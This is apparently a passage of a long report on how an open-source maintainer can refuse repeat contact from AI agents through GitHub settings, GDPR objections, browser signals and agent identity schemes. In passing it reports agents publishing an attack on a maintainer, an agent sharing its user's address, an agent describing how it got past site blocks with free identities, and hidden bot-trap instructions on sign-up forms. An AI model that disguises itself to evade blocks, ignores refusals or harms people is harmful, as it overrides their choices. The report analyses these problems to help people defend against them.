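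Trust in an account also doesn't guarantee who is using it. Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that limits on outsiders reduce the volume of bad submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. In two major incidents, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, attackers published the malicious releases from accounts that projects already trusted. The more ordinary risk for the maintainer is that somebody she vouched for later hands their account to an agent.

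The table applies each method to pull requests from agents that the maintainer hasn't made collaborators.

| Method | What the agent meets, and when | Which repeat contacts it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution guide | Text, if it opens the file before contributing | All four, but only if the agent reads and obeys it |
| AGENTS.md | Text in its context when it starts work on the code | All four, if the agent's software loads the file and the agent obeys |
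| Account block | An error at its next attempt | Later sessions, and other instances on the same account |
| Pull request limit | An error while it has too many open | None, but it slows all four |
| Collaborators only | An error at its first attempt | All four |
| Vouching | A rejection when it submits | All four, unless someone vouches for the account |

None of these methods stops email, or attacks published elsewhere, such as the one on matplotlib's maintainer.

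### Do barriers turn away human newcomers?

One developer called GitHub's February settings "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software) and objected that they would keep out new members. Others replied that maintainers have always been free to decline outside contributions and had been asking for such a setting for years. Maintainers do have that freedom, but a rule that admits only collaborators still shuts out the many people who start with a small fix to a stranger's project. GitHub's planned exemptions wouldn't help them, since newcomers have no merged changes and often have new accounts.

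Some newcomers also depend on agents. Koc reports that a good proportion of the first-time pull requests OpenClaw accepted came from people who aren't developers and had a specific problem to solve. OpenClaw is itself an agent, so it probably attracts more such people than most projects do, but a strict ban on agents would exclude them from any project that adopted it.

Matplotlib gives newcomers another way to join the project. It holds a monthly meeting for them and runs a private chat room where experienced developers answer questions and review work before newcomers submit it. It also closes AI-generated pull requests for the easy tasks it reserves for newcomers. All of this takes maintainers time, but they spend it on people who might stay with the project.

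A lone volunteer can't do as much. The maintainer of daybook could accept code only from people who have been vouched for, and ask newcomers to introduce themselves in an issue first. An agent could write an introduction too, but reading two sentences takes her far less time than reviewing code. This seems better than closing the project to everyone she doesn't know.

### Who can refuse on behalf of a project?

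The maintainer can speak for daybook because she runs it alone. On larger projects, anyone with administrator rights can change the settings, whether or not the others have agreed. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (Choinière, 2026), an administrator of the mapping software GRASS tells its steering committee that he set the limit to 20 open pull requests per user when the feature came out. He was replying to a colleague who had just discovered the feature, two months after its release. Nobody seems to have minded such a mild limit, but he could have set it as low as one in the same way.

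Maintainers may also disagree about agents. The simplest rule is that each person decides about their own inbox and the project decides about its repository. If one maintainer likes hearing from agents, agents can write to that person, but they still have to follow the project's published policy before they open a pull request. Otherwise an agent could keep asking until it found a maintainer who said yes.

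Because AGENTS.md is part of the repository, anyone who copies the code also copies the project's refusal. The Linux distribution Debian's copy of llama.cpp contains the original project's refusal of mostly AI-generated pull requests. A copy of the graphics software Processing on an independent site contains Processing's *AGENTS.md* (2025), which refuses fully AI-generated ones. This is useful in a mirror, an identical copy on another site, because it belongs to the same project. But people who start a fork, a copy they develop separately, may welcome agents, and until they edit the file they are passing on a refusal they never made.

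Blocks, limits and lists of collaborators are settings on the host, so they don't travel with the code. An agent that can't open a pull request on GitHub may be able to open one on a mirror elsewhere. The maintainer can deal with most of this by naming her official repository in the refusal and switching off pull requests on any mirror she controls. She can't switch them off on other people's forks, but those pull requests go to the people who run the forks, who can refuse them.

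## Does the GDPR right to object stop an agent from coming back?

GitHub's settings can block an agent's code from daybook but not its emails to the maintainer. In the European Union, she can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people object to an organisation's use of their personal data, including their email address. An organisation that ignores a valid objection risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

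Suppose she lives in Dublin and Alder has its office in Berlin. Alder's agent finds her email address in the public history of her code, saves it and writes to her. She replies, "please hold off with the bots".

### What Article 21 lets her refuse

An organisation needs a legal basis for using someone's data, such as consent or a contract. The maintainer gave no consent and has no contract with Alder, so Alder would have to rely on "legitimate interests", meaning a lawful aim that her own interests don't outweigh. If her interests do outweigh that aim, Alder broke the law the first time it wrote to her.

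Article 21(1) lets her object to data use on that basis, for reasons to do with her own situation. She could say that she maintains daybook alone in her spare time. Alder then has to stop using her data unless it can show "compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. Draft guidelines issued in 2024 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, interpret such grounds strictly. Protecting an organisation's systems from serious and immediate harm might qualify, but the usefulness of the data probably would not. Alder's wish to submit a bug fix falls far short of this standard. A warning that criminals are exploiting a flaw in daybook might meet it, though a person at Alder could send that instead of the agent.

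Paragraphs 2 and 3 give her a stronger right to object to direct marketing. She doesn't have to give a reason, and Alder can't argue that its interests matter more. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to object to processing of personal data*, says a company must stop as soon as it receives such an objection. For other objections, the GDPR gives companies a month to respond, and up to three in complicated cases.

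The GDPR doesn't define direct marketing, so it isn't obvious which right she has against an offer of a free bug fix. In November 2025 the EU's Court of Justice treated a free newsletter as direct marketing because it promoted the publisher's paid service. If Alder gives away fixes to win customers, its offers are probably direct marketing too. The AI Village's thank-you emails advertised nothing, so a recipient in the EU would have had to rely on paragraph 1.

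Article 21, in the GDPR's *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, also requires Alder to tell her about these rights no later than its first message, clearly and separately from everything else. Another article requires that message to name Alder and explain where it got her address. If an agent's email followed these rules, it would solve much of the attribution problem, because she would know from the start whom to refuse.

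Paragraph 6 covers scientific research and statistics. A university that ran agents as an experiment would also have to respect her objection, unless it needed her data for a task in the public interest.

She doesn't have to use a form or cite the GDPR to object. The law requires companies to make objecting easy, so Alder would be unwise to ignore "please hold off with the bots" because she didn't click a link. The new American robocall rule, by contrast, lets companies choose how people must refuse. She objected only to agents, so a person at Alder could presumably still write to her.

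### Whom the objection binds

An objection binds the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data for a controller and follows its instructions.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, applied these roles to agents in February 2026 in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. Pliauškaitė describes the AEPD as the first European authority to publish such detailed guidance on the subject. The AEPD recommends asking what role each company would have if people did the same work without an agent. A company that uses an agent for its own purposes is the controller. A supplier that provides the agent as a service is a processor, and so is an outside language model service that receives personal data for the task. Alder is therefore the controller for the email to the maintainer, whichever model wrote it.

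The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, likewise holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, but says agents bring new risks, including over the division between controllers and processors. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the ICO's view that an AI's agency does not remove "human, and therefore organisational, responsibility".

Her objection to Alder covers every session and instance, and it still applies if Alder changes models. Alder also can't easily blame the agent. In 2024 the Court of Justice heard the case of a German lawyer who kept receiving a legal publisher's marketing after he had objected and complained. It ruled that the publisher could not escape paying damages merely by saying that an employee had failed to follow instructions. The ruling concerns people who work for a controller, but it would be odd if a company had a better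 excuse when its software failed to follow an instruction. The lawyer still had to prove that the marketing had harmed him, and harm from one unwanted email is hard to prove.

The model provider can become a controller too if it uses the maintainer's emails for its own purposes, such as training. She can then object to the provider about that use. On December 4, the Irish regulator disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could reach. The regulator told the companies that such training would breach the GDPR, and they have now promised not to do it. It also pointed out that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know the agent is there. The regulator is still assessing other issues with agents, and the statement does not address unwanted contact.

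Personal agents are harder to classify, because Meta and the user share control of a Muse. How far her objection extends depends on how a court divides responsibility between them.

| Controller | Whom she can object to | What the objection would cover |
|---|---|---|
| A business such as Alder | Alder | All agents that Alder runs |
| The user alone | The user, if the GDPR applies to them | That user's agent |
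| Meta alone | Meta | Every Muse |
| The user and Meta jointly | Either of them | Probably only that user's agent |

In 2018 the Court of Justice found that the Jehovah's Witnesses community in Finland was jointly responsible with its members for notes they took while preaching door to door. The community didn't need access to the notes to be responsible, because it organised and encouraged the preaching. Meta has more technical control over Muse than the community had over its members' notebooks, but it doesn't choose whom Muse users approach. The congregations also kept a list of people who had asked for no more visits, which members consulted, and Muse would need a similar list.

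### How far an objection can travel

Birch and Cedar are separate controllers, so her objection to Alder doesn't bind them. It can still reach some other companies indirectly:

1. While Alder considers an objection under paragraph 1, she can demand restriction under Article 18. Alder may then keep her data but generally not use it, which stops its agents from writing to her during the month it has to respond.
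2. If the objection succeeds, she can demand erasure under Article 17.
3. Article 19 requires Alder to tell everyone to whom it disclosed her data about the erasure or restriction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Alder must also name those recipients if she asks.
4. If Alder published her data, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that she wants links and copies removed.

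Article 19 doesn't mention objections. If Alder stops writing to her but erases and restricts nothing, it has nothing to report to the recipients of her data, so she should ask for erasure when she objects. A recipient that learns of the erasure must then decide whether it still has a legal basis for keeping its own copy, but the notice doesn't forbid it to write to her.

A Belgian case about telephone directories shows how this route can work and why a refusal may still fail. Proximus, a directory publisher, left out a subscriber's details at his request. His phone company then sent a routine update that did not mark the details as confidential, and Proximus's software published them again. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that when several companies rely on the same consent, a person can withdraw it by telling just one of them. That company must then tell the companies it got the data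 from and the companies it gave the data to.

The ruling doesn't directly cover Alder's email, because Alder doesn't rely on the maintainer's consent and so has no withdrawal of consent to pass on. But if a data broker sold her address to Alder, Birch and Cedar with her consent, she might need to withdraw it only once. If each company's agent instead found the address in her public code, there is no chain of disclosure along which her refusal could be passed.

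*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by CIANum, a French advisory council on AI, points out that people may struggle to find out which agent collected their data, where it is stored, whether another agent received it, and which controller to contact. Each agent in a group can have its own memory, so erasing someone's data completely may require searching all of them.

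### Keeping data in order to leave someone alone

Alder has to keep some of the maintainer's data to obey her objection. If it erases everything, its agents can find her address again next week and write to her as if for the first time. Regulators accept this. Britain's regulator advises companies to put people who object to marketing on a suppression list instead of deleting all their data, and to keep only the data needed to recognise them. France's regulator tells companies to keep a record of a marketing objection for at least three years and to use it for nothing else.

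Alder's outbound check requires only the maintainer's address, user name and project name. Keeping her exact words too is reasonable while the scope of her refusal is unclear, but keeping them for years would be harder to justify.

Following some privacy advice can erase an agent's record of refusals. The AEPD recommends separate memories for separate uses, strict time limits on storage and, in some cases, storing nothing. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency also advised consumers to review their agents' memory and history. This advice helps protect the user, but if the memory contains the only record of a stranger's refusal, deleting it lets the agent write to that person again. Keeping refusals in a separate suppression list avoids this conflict. The AEPD also wants controllers to design an agent's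 memory so that people can exercise their rights, including the right to object.

If Alder sent its list to Birch and Cedar, it would disclose her address to companies she has never dealt with, and it would need a legal basis for that. If she puts herself on a shared registry, she can agree to that disclosure in advance.

### Where the GDPR stops protecting her

The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals who use data for purely personal or household purposes, such as keeping friends' addresses. Someone whose Muse asks a neighbour about a bicycle is probably exempt, so the neighbour would have no right under the GDPR to object to that person's use of their data. The AEPD's guidance expressly excludes domestic use.

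The exemption ends where the activity becomes professional or commercial, or reaches too far beyond the home. In 2003 the Court of Justice refused it to a Swedish parish volunteer who had put information about her colleagues on a public website. The court also refused it to the Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes, because they were preaching to people outside their own circle. A freelancer whose agent looks for clients would not be exempt. MJ Rathbun's deployer probably wouldn't be either, since the agent published an attack on a named person. The exemption is less clear for a hobbyist whose agent privately emails 200 maintainers, but the preaching case suggests that the GDPR applies.

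Even when the user is exempt, Meta has duties of its own, because the GDPR, according to its preamble, still applies to those who provide the means for household activities. But if Meta is only the user's processor, those duties don't include answering the maintainer's objection.

The right also belongs only to people. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a data subject as an identifiable, living natural person, so neither the daybook project nor a company can object. An address such as bugs@daybook.example may not be personal data, although she could argue that it is if she is known to be the only person who reads it.

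An agent can sometimes reach her without using any personal data. If daybook belongs to an organisation's account on the code-hosting site, the agent needs only the project's name to open a pull request. The agent starts using her data if it mentions @dreyes or copies her name from the project's files.

If the deployer is anonymous, the law may forbid the agent's next message, but nobody can enforce it. Guidance hasn't helped much with such agents. PPC Land reports that the Dutch regulator warned people in February 2026 against OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, but the warning was about data breaches and account takeovers rather than unwanted contact.

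Deployers abroad are easier to identify but may be just as hard to punish. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI more than €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU and says the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

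### The separate rule on unsolicited messages

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which member states apply through their own laws, also covers marketing email. Under Article 13, a company needs a person's consent before sending marketing by email or automated call. It may email its own customers about similar products without consent if it let them refuse when it collected the address and lets them refuse again in every message. A company may not hide its identity or omit an address for opting out.

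This helps the maintainer more than an objection can, because silence counts as a refusal, as it does under the American rule on artificial voices.

| Repeat contact by marketing email | Her objection to Alder | ePrivacy consent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's agent, later session | Forbids it | Forbids it without her consent |
| Another Alder instance | Forbids it | Same |
| Birch's agent, same model | No direct effect | Same |
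| Cedar's agent, another model | No direct effect | Same |

The rule covers only marketing, so it wouldn't stop an AI Village thank-you note or a bug fix from someone with nothing to sell. It also protects individuals more than companies, and some countries might give her university address weaker protection because the university is the email service's customer. The ban doesn't block messages either, and spammers who hide their identity still ignore it after more than 20 years.

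### Could she object before anyone writes?

Article 21(5) lets people object "by automated means using technical specifications" when they use online services. The maintainer might put a machine-readable refusal next to her address, so that any agent that finds the address also finds the refusal. If a court treated this as an objection to each controller whose agent read it, a single statement could bind Alder, Birch and Cedar. No court appears to have decided this for agents, and a deployer could argue that the maintainer must know who is using her data before she can object.

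A German case gives her some support. In 2023 a Berlin court barred LinkedIn from telling users that it ignored Do Not Track, a browser signal against online tracking. The court reasoned that people can object through such a signal. But LinkedIn's users were visiting its website, and the maintainer may never have used any of Alder's services.

The EDPB's closest guidance is about scraping web pages to train generative AI. In the version it adopted for consultation in July 2026, opt-out tools count in a developer's favour when its interests are weighed against other people's, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The EDPB also tells developers to avoid sites that block scraping through robots.txt, ai.txt or CAPTCHAs (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). The same reasoning could count against Alder if its agent took her address from a page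 that refused agents, but the EDPB was not writing about agents that contact people.

### What law added to a browser signal

Two American browser signals show how much a legal duty can matter. Browsers began offering Do Not Track around 2011. A user switched it on once, and the browser then sent "DNT: 1" with every request, so the website didn't have to remember the refusal.

Websites were free to ignore Do Not Track, and most did. A 2013 California law required them to disclose how they responded to the signal but not to obey it. The group trying to standardise it closed in 2019 without winning enough support, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025. Kochar and colleagues blame the signal's failure on its dependence on self-regulation. That is probably the main reason, but advertisers and privacy groups also never agreed on what "tracking" meant. When Microsoft switched the signal on by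 default in 2012, advertisers argued that it no longer expressed a user's choice.

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, works in almost the same way. The browser sends the signal "Sec-GPC: 1". California law lets people refuse the sale or sharing of their data, and businesses there must accept the signal as that refusal.

Companies that ignore the signal can now lose money. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after California accused it of selling customers' data without telling them and of ignoring the signal. Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million in February 2026. California alleged, among other things, that Disney applied the signal only to the device that sent it, even when the customer was logged in to an account and Disney could recognise them on other devices. A deployer might similarly apply the maintainer's refusal to only one instance of an agent.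 According to Kochar and colleagues, the attorneys general of Colorado and Connecticut have also brought enforcement actions over the signal.

Even so, many websites don't comply. Zimmeck and colleagues made visits from California to thousands of websites and checked those that recorded visitors' privacy choices in a standard format. About 44% of the sites they checked fully registered the opt-out in December 2023, and about 45% did two months later. Consumer Reports tested 40 online retailers in 2025 and found that 12 appeared to ignore opt-out requests. Kochar and colleagues describe compliance as improving steadily but slowly.

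From January 2027, California will require every browser to include the signal. Users will still have to switch it on, but they won't need to install a special browser first.

People can't use Global Privacy Control to refuse an agent's email, because the signal is attached to requests their own browser sends. When Cedar's agent writes to the maintainer first, she has sent nothing that could carry the signal. Researchers have built prototypes in which one agent passes the signal to another, but there it expressed the wishes of the agents' own user.

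### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar duty in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Article 88b would have required websites to honour machine-readable privacy choices from browsers. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, calls it the only proposal in the package that wasn't mainly for companies' benefit. By June 2026, after intense lobbying, the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to delete the article.

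The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces that the Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the position drops the article. Websites would instead have to wait four months before asking again for consent to cookies, down from six months in an earlier version. Someone who regularly visits 50 websites and always refuses could still get 150 requests a year, all of which one browser setting could have answered.

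Another change could affect agents more directly. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Council's text would allow companies to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests. Many companies already rely on that basis, but its use for training has been legally disputed. The maintainer could still object under Article 21(1), which applies to that basis. The Commission's original proposal also included an unconditional right to object to this use of data, so she would not have had to give reasons.

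White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council would also keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Those standards could affect how companies share scrambled suppression lists.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Cornelißen expects it to do in February 2027. Rijo reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's camps were still far apart in early October.

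## Would verified agent identity make refusals stick?

All penalties and most blocks depend on knowing who sent a message, so several groups are designing ways for AI agents to prove who they are, or at least who is responsible for them.

### What has to be identified

An agent's identity can refer to the running copy, its user, its deployer or the model inside it. Verifying each one lets the maintainer block a different set of later contacts.

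| What she can recognise and block | Repeat contacts this stops | Who else it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | Later sessions, if the identity outlasts the session | Nobody |
| One user, such as an Alder employee | Later sessions and other instances working for that user | That user's other agents |
| Alder | Later sessions and all other Alder instances | Nobody outside Alder |
| The model or its provider | Both of those, and Birch's agent | Every other deployer on that model |
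| Any AI agent | All four | Agents she might have welcomed |

Her refusal covers all AI agents, so her filter would need only a reliable label showing that a message came from an agent. A regulator would also need Cedar's name.

Blocking a model is too broad for someone who has refused only Alder, and it fails when a deployer changes models, as MJ Rathbun's deployer did. Identifying a single instance is too narrow, since Alder can start another copy in seconds.

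### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth, the scheme closest to general use, lets an agent sign its requests to websites. Bots may want to prove that they belong to a company or developer, or are part of a product, according to *WG Action*, the IETF's announcement of the working group behind the scheme. The current text is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google. The working group adopted their draft on September 1, 2026, as revision 00, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). It is still a draft and expires in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

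Suppose Alder's agent fills in the contact form on daybook.example.

1. Alder has created a pair of keys. It signs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check its signatures with the public key.
2. Alder has published the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed location on its own domain.
3. The agent's software signs selected parts of the request. These must include the name of the site and the Signature-Agent header, which gives the location of the directory. The software also states when the signature expires, preferably within 24 hours.
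4. The server at daybook.example reads the header, fetches the directory and finds the matching key. It keeps a copy for later requests.
5. The server checks the signature. The result is "verified", "invalid" or, if it couldn't get the key, "unverified".
6. The server applies the maintainer's own rule for that directory's address. If she has blocked Alder, it rejects the request.

With shortened codes, the request looks like this:

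```
POST /contact HTTP/1.1
Host: daybook.example
Signature-Agent: alder="https://agents.alder.example"
Signature-Input: alder=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
  "signature-agent";key="alder");created=1796464800;
  expires=1796465100;keyid="k7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: alder=:mZ4t...:
```

"@authority" stands for the site's name, "@method" for the type of request and "@path" for the page. The two long numbers are times in seconds, and they make this signature valid for five minutes.

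A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at agents.alder.example signed those parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an agent's identity, so the signature doesn't show that an AI model took part either.

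The signature above also doesn't cover the text in the form. Alder can add and sign a digest, a short code computed from the message, but the draft doesn't require it. Without a digest, the maintainer can show that Alder's key signed a submission to her form, but not what the submission contained, which could matter if she complained to a regulator.

### What her block can and can't do

A block on Alder's directory stops the first two repeat contacts through her website, because it applies to every session and instance that signs as Alder. Alder can replace its keys without losing its identity, because the server identifies it by the directory's address, not the key. Birch and Cedar have their own addresses, so she would have to block each separately.

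Alder could also give each of its agents a separate address, which Meunier and Major recommend for agents that an operator wants to tell apart. But somebody who blocks Alder's bug finder might then still hear from its sales agent.

The maintainer also can't block agents by rejecting unsigned requests. People's browsers don't sign their requests either, so she would shut out her human visitors.

At a working group meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone could publish someone else's public key at their own address, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. The September draft tells servers to match each key with the address that published it. Someone who copies Alder's public key still can't sign new requests, because signing requires the private key.

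If the private key leaks, Alder has no quick way to revoke it. Alder can remove the public key from the directory, but a server that has saved a copy may keep accepting the leaked key until the copy expires. With the one-day storage period in one of the draft's examples, a thief could use Alder's name for up to a day after the removal.

For personal agents, the signature usually identifies the platform. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents". These mostly take directions from individual users, but the company that runs the agent's browser signs the requests. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person. If Muse signed its requests this way, the maintainer could keep every user's Muse off her website with one block on Meta. But if a user's Muse harassed her, only Meta could tell her who the user was.

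### Who signs, and who checks

Google signs some of the requests from its Google-Agent. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking IP addresses because many requests remain unsigned. CHEQ, which sells bot protection, reports that OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent and that Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its bots' requests.

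Support is more common among the companies that stand between agents and websites. Cloudflare and Akamai both verify signatures, and Akamai lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block a verified bot. AWS (2025) added verification to its web firewall in November 2025 and announced that the firewall now automatically allows verified agents. A signature can therefore help an agent get in. Alder's agent would benefit from having signed if the maintainer used that firewall and left the setting alone.

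Few agents identified themselves at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with AI. Seven had stable, published names and internet addresses that sites could use to recognise them, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The researchers didn't test the products, so some may disclose more or less than their documentation suggests. The count also predates Google's experiment.

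*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots by sending seven browsing agents to a website built for the study, where they had to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Six completed the tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. ChatGPT Agent got through even though OpenAI signs its requests, so a signature doesn't keep an agent out unless the site has a rule that refuses that agent.

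The same researchers cite a 2026 report in which DataDome, another seller of bot protection, states that 80% of agents don't identify themselves properly and 80% of sites don't check. The company has an interest in high numbers, but these broadly agree with the index.

### Recognising agents that don't cooperate

Sites can sometimes recognise an agent by how it behaves. In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to the button they clicked, whereas people's moved across the page. Agents also typed much faster and more evenly, or pasted whole passages. The researchers' software told all seven agents apart from one another and from 56 students.

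Kang, Jeong and colleagues (*Whose Agent Are You?*, 2026) identified six agent products with 100% accuracy by combining behaviour with technical details of the connection. Both studies tested a small, known set of agents on the researchers' own websites. When Wang and colleagues tried their software on a task it hadn't been trained on, its score fell as low as 0.63 (1 is perfect) from behaviour alone, but stayed above 0.93 when they added details of the browser.

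This kind of detection suits a refusal of all agents because it doesn't require their cooperation. But a site that treats a lack of mouse movement as a sign of automation could lock out people who use a keyboard or screen reader. Agents' makers can also program them to imitate human movement once sites start blocking agents that don't.

Detection identifies the product but not who deployed it. If the maintainer learns that a visitor was Skyvern, an open-source agent that anybody can run, she still doesn't know whom to complain about.

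### Two emails to Bruce Schneier

In 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier received two emails from senders who called themselves autonomous AI agents. He reproduced both on September 2 in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. Nobody has verified that software wrote and sent them without a person's direction. When a reader suggested that a human might be pretending, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI.

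The first email came from "Tenner", which claimed to have a server, a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. It was not allowed to use the operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. Tenner reported declaring itself an AI in the first line of every post. In 20 hours no identity check had stopped it, because sites turned it away earlier with CAPTCHAs, minimum account ages and blocks on its internet address. "Declared and undeclared draw the same 403," Tenner complained, referring to the code a web server sends when it refuses a request.

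That account could be invented, but the incentive it describes is real. In Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare probably blocked Manus because it had identified itself, while four agents that don't sign their requests got in. But ChatGPT Agent, which also identified itself, got in too.

The person who wrote the second email had surveyed the sign-up forms of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of 257 sites that required an application, eight had hidden or open instructions meant for bots. One told bots to ignore the form's questions and answer a sum instead, which would expose any model that obeyed. Such traps catch only models that follow instructions from web pages. A model that has learned to ignore those instructions gets through, and it may also ignore a refusal written on the same page.

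A refuser has trouble rewarding honesty. Suppose a contact with the maintainer is worth $1 to Cedar, and the maintainer's filter rejects every declared agent and 70% of disguised ones. Declaring earns Cedar nothing, while hiding earns 30 cents on average. Hiding is profitable unless each discovery costs Cedar more than about 43 cents, because 0.7 × $0.43 is roughly $0.30. If the filter catches only 10% of disguised agents, that threshold rises to $9.

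The maintainer can't make up the difference by treating honest agents better, because she wants them to leave. She could let them write to a folder she opens once a month, but many deployers would see little value in that. The reward has to come from people who welcome agents. If online shops gave identified agents faster access and shut out any that had hidden their identity elsewhere, Cedar would lose more by hiding from the maintainer. CHEQ reports that Shopify already gives signed agents higher limits. But Web Bot Auth gives sites no way to report agents to each other, so Shopify wouldn't hear about Cedar's behaviour at daybook.

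### Proposals that name someone responsible

Other proposals try to connect an agent to a person or company. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each running instance an ID that people dealing with it could use to look up information such as its safety certificates and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They consider IDs most useful where AI systems can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting real people. The maintainer could use an ID to find Alder and send it her refusal. But if the record named only the instance, it would not help her once that session ended.

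In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues went further and proposed ways to bind agents to legal identities and to route their traffic through separate channels. If agents' messages came through their own channel, she could close it and keep the human one open. That would block all four repeat contacts, provided the agents didn't use the human channel.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", with three digital tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third, the delegation token, records that the user allows the agent to act and within what limits. A website can check all three, and the user can withdraw the permission. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a similar token that links an agent to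 its user's account without revealing who the user is.

Delegation tokens would have helped Matt Robb, whose agent sold his keyboard and gave out his address, if he had set narrow limits. They do less for the people an agent contacts. A token can prove that an Alder employee told the agent to email the maintainer. She may want to know that when she complains, but the employee can authorize the email without her consent.

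The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a white paper on agents in October 2025, with South as lead editor. It found existing standards good enough for agents within one company. It left open, among other harder problems, how to withdraw permission after a task has passed between agents at several companies. A stranger's refusal is unlikely to reach the last agent in the chain if even the user's own withdrawal may not.

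NIST, the US standards institute, is also focusing on organisations' own agents. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how a company can identify its agents, control what they may access and log what they do. NIST launched a wider initiative on agent standards that month. With good logs, Alder could find out which of its agents had ignored a refusal, but the maintainer could see them only if Alder shared them or a court ordered it to.

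*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a court needs. It argues that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would record each agent in an independent legal registry and tie it to at least one identified person or company. Other organisations would check that an agent was registered before admitting it. The design also includes a "legal kill switch" to end an agent's authority.

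AULA also attaches legal rules to each agent, including the legislation that applies to a particular act, in a form that software can evaluate while the agent works. If a law required agents to respect a do-not-contact registry, this software could check the registry before the agent sent a message. This doesn't require a new kind of liability. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. But governments would have to set up AULA's registry or recognise one, and the researchers list agents outside the framework among its limits.

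| Scheme | Who issues the identity | Who can withdraw it | How a third party's refusal could take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The signer | The signer, by removing its key | A website blocks the signer |
| IDs for AI systems | The deployer, in one suggested version | The issuer | The refuser looks up whom to contact |
| Authenticated delegation | An identity provider and the user | The user can end the delegation | The user or website has to act on it |
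| AULA | An independent legal registry | The legal kill switch ends the agent's authority | A law on refusals becomes a rule that software applies |

### New identities are cheap

A deployer that expects to be blocked can get a new identity by buying another domain for about $10 a year. If it contacts 1,000 people before blocks make the domain unusable, the domain adds one cent to the cost of each contact. If recipients share their blocks and shut it out after 10 contacts, the domain adds $1 per contact. The AI caller in the earlier example gained 45 cents per call, so an extra $1 would deter it but an extra cent wouldn't.

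Some identities are free. Tenner reported making a working email address without a domain, card or phone number, using a public service that gives every internet address a name. Six of the seven messages sent from the email address were accepted, and a small provider with stricter rules refused the other.

Charging more for an identity makes it more expensive to abandon. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, mention a $100 payment or proof of being a registered company as possible conditions for getting one. Even if a $100 identity lasts for 1,000 contacts, it adds 10 cents to the cost of each. A refundable deposit would be fairer, because honest deployers would get their money back.

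Distrusting new identities has a similar effect and drawback. Friedman and Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that when anyone can start again under a new name, communities protect themselves by treating newcomers worse. A student running their first agent would then start with the same low standing as a spammer using their fiftieth domain.

### Open models need no issuer

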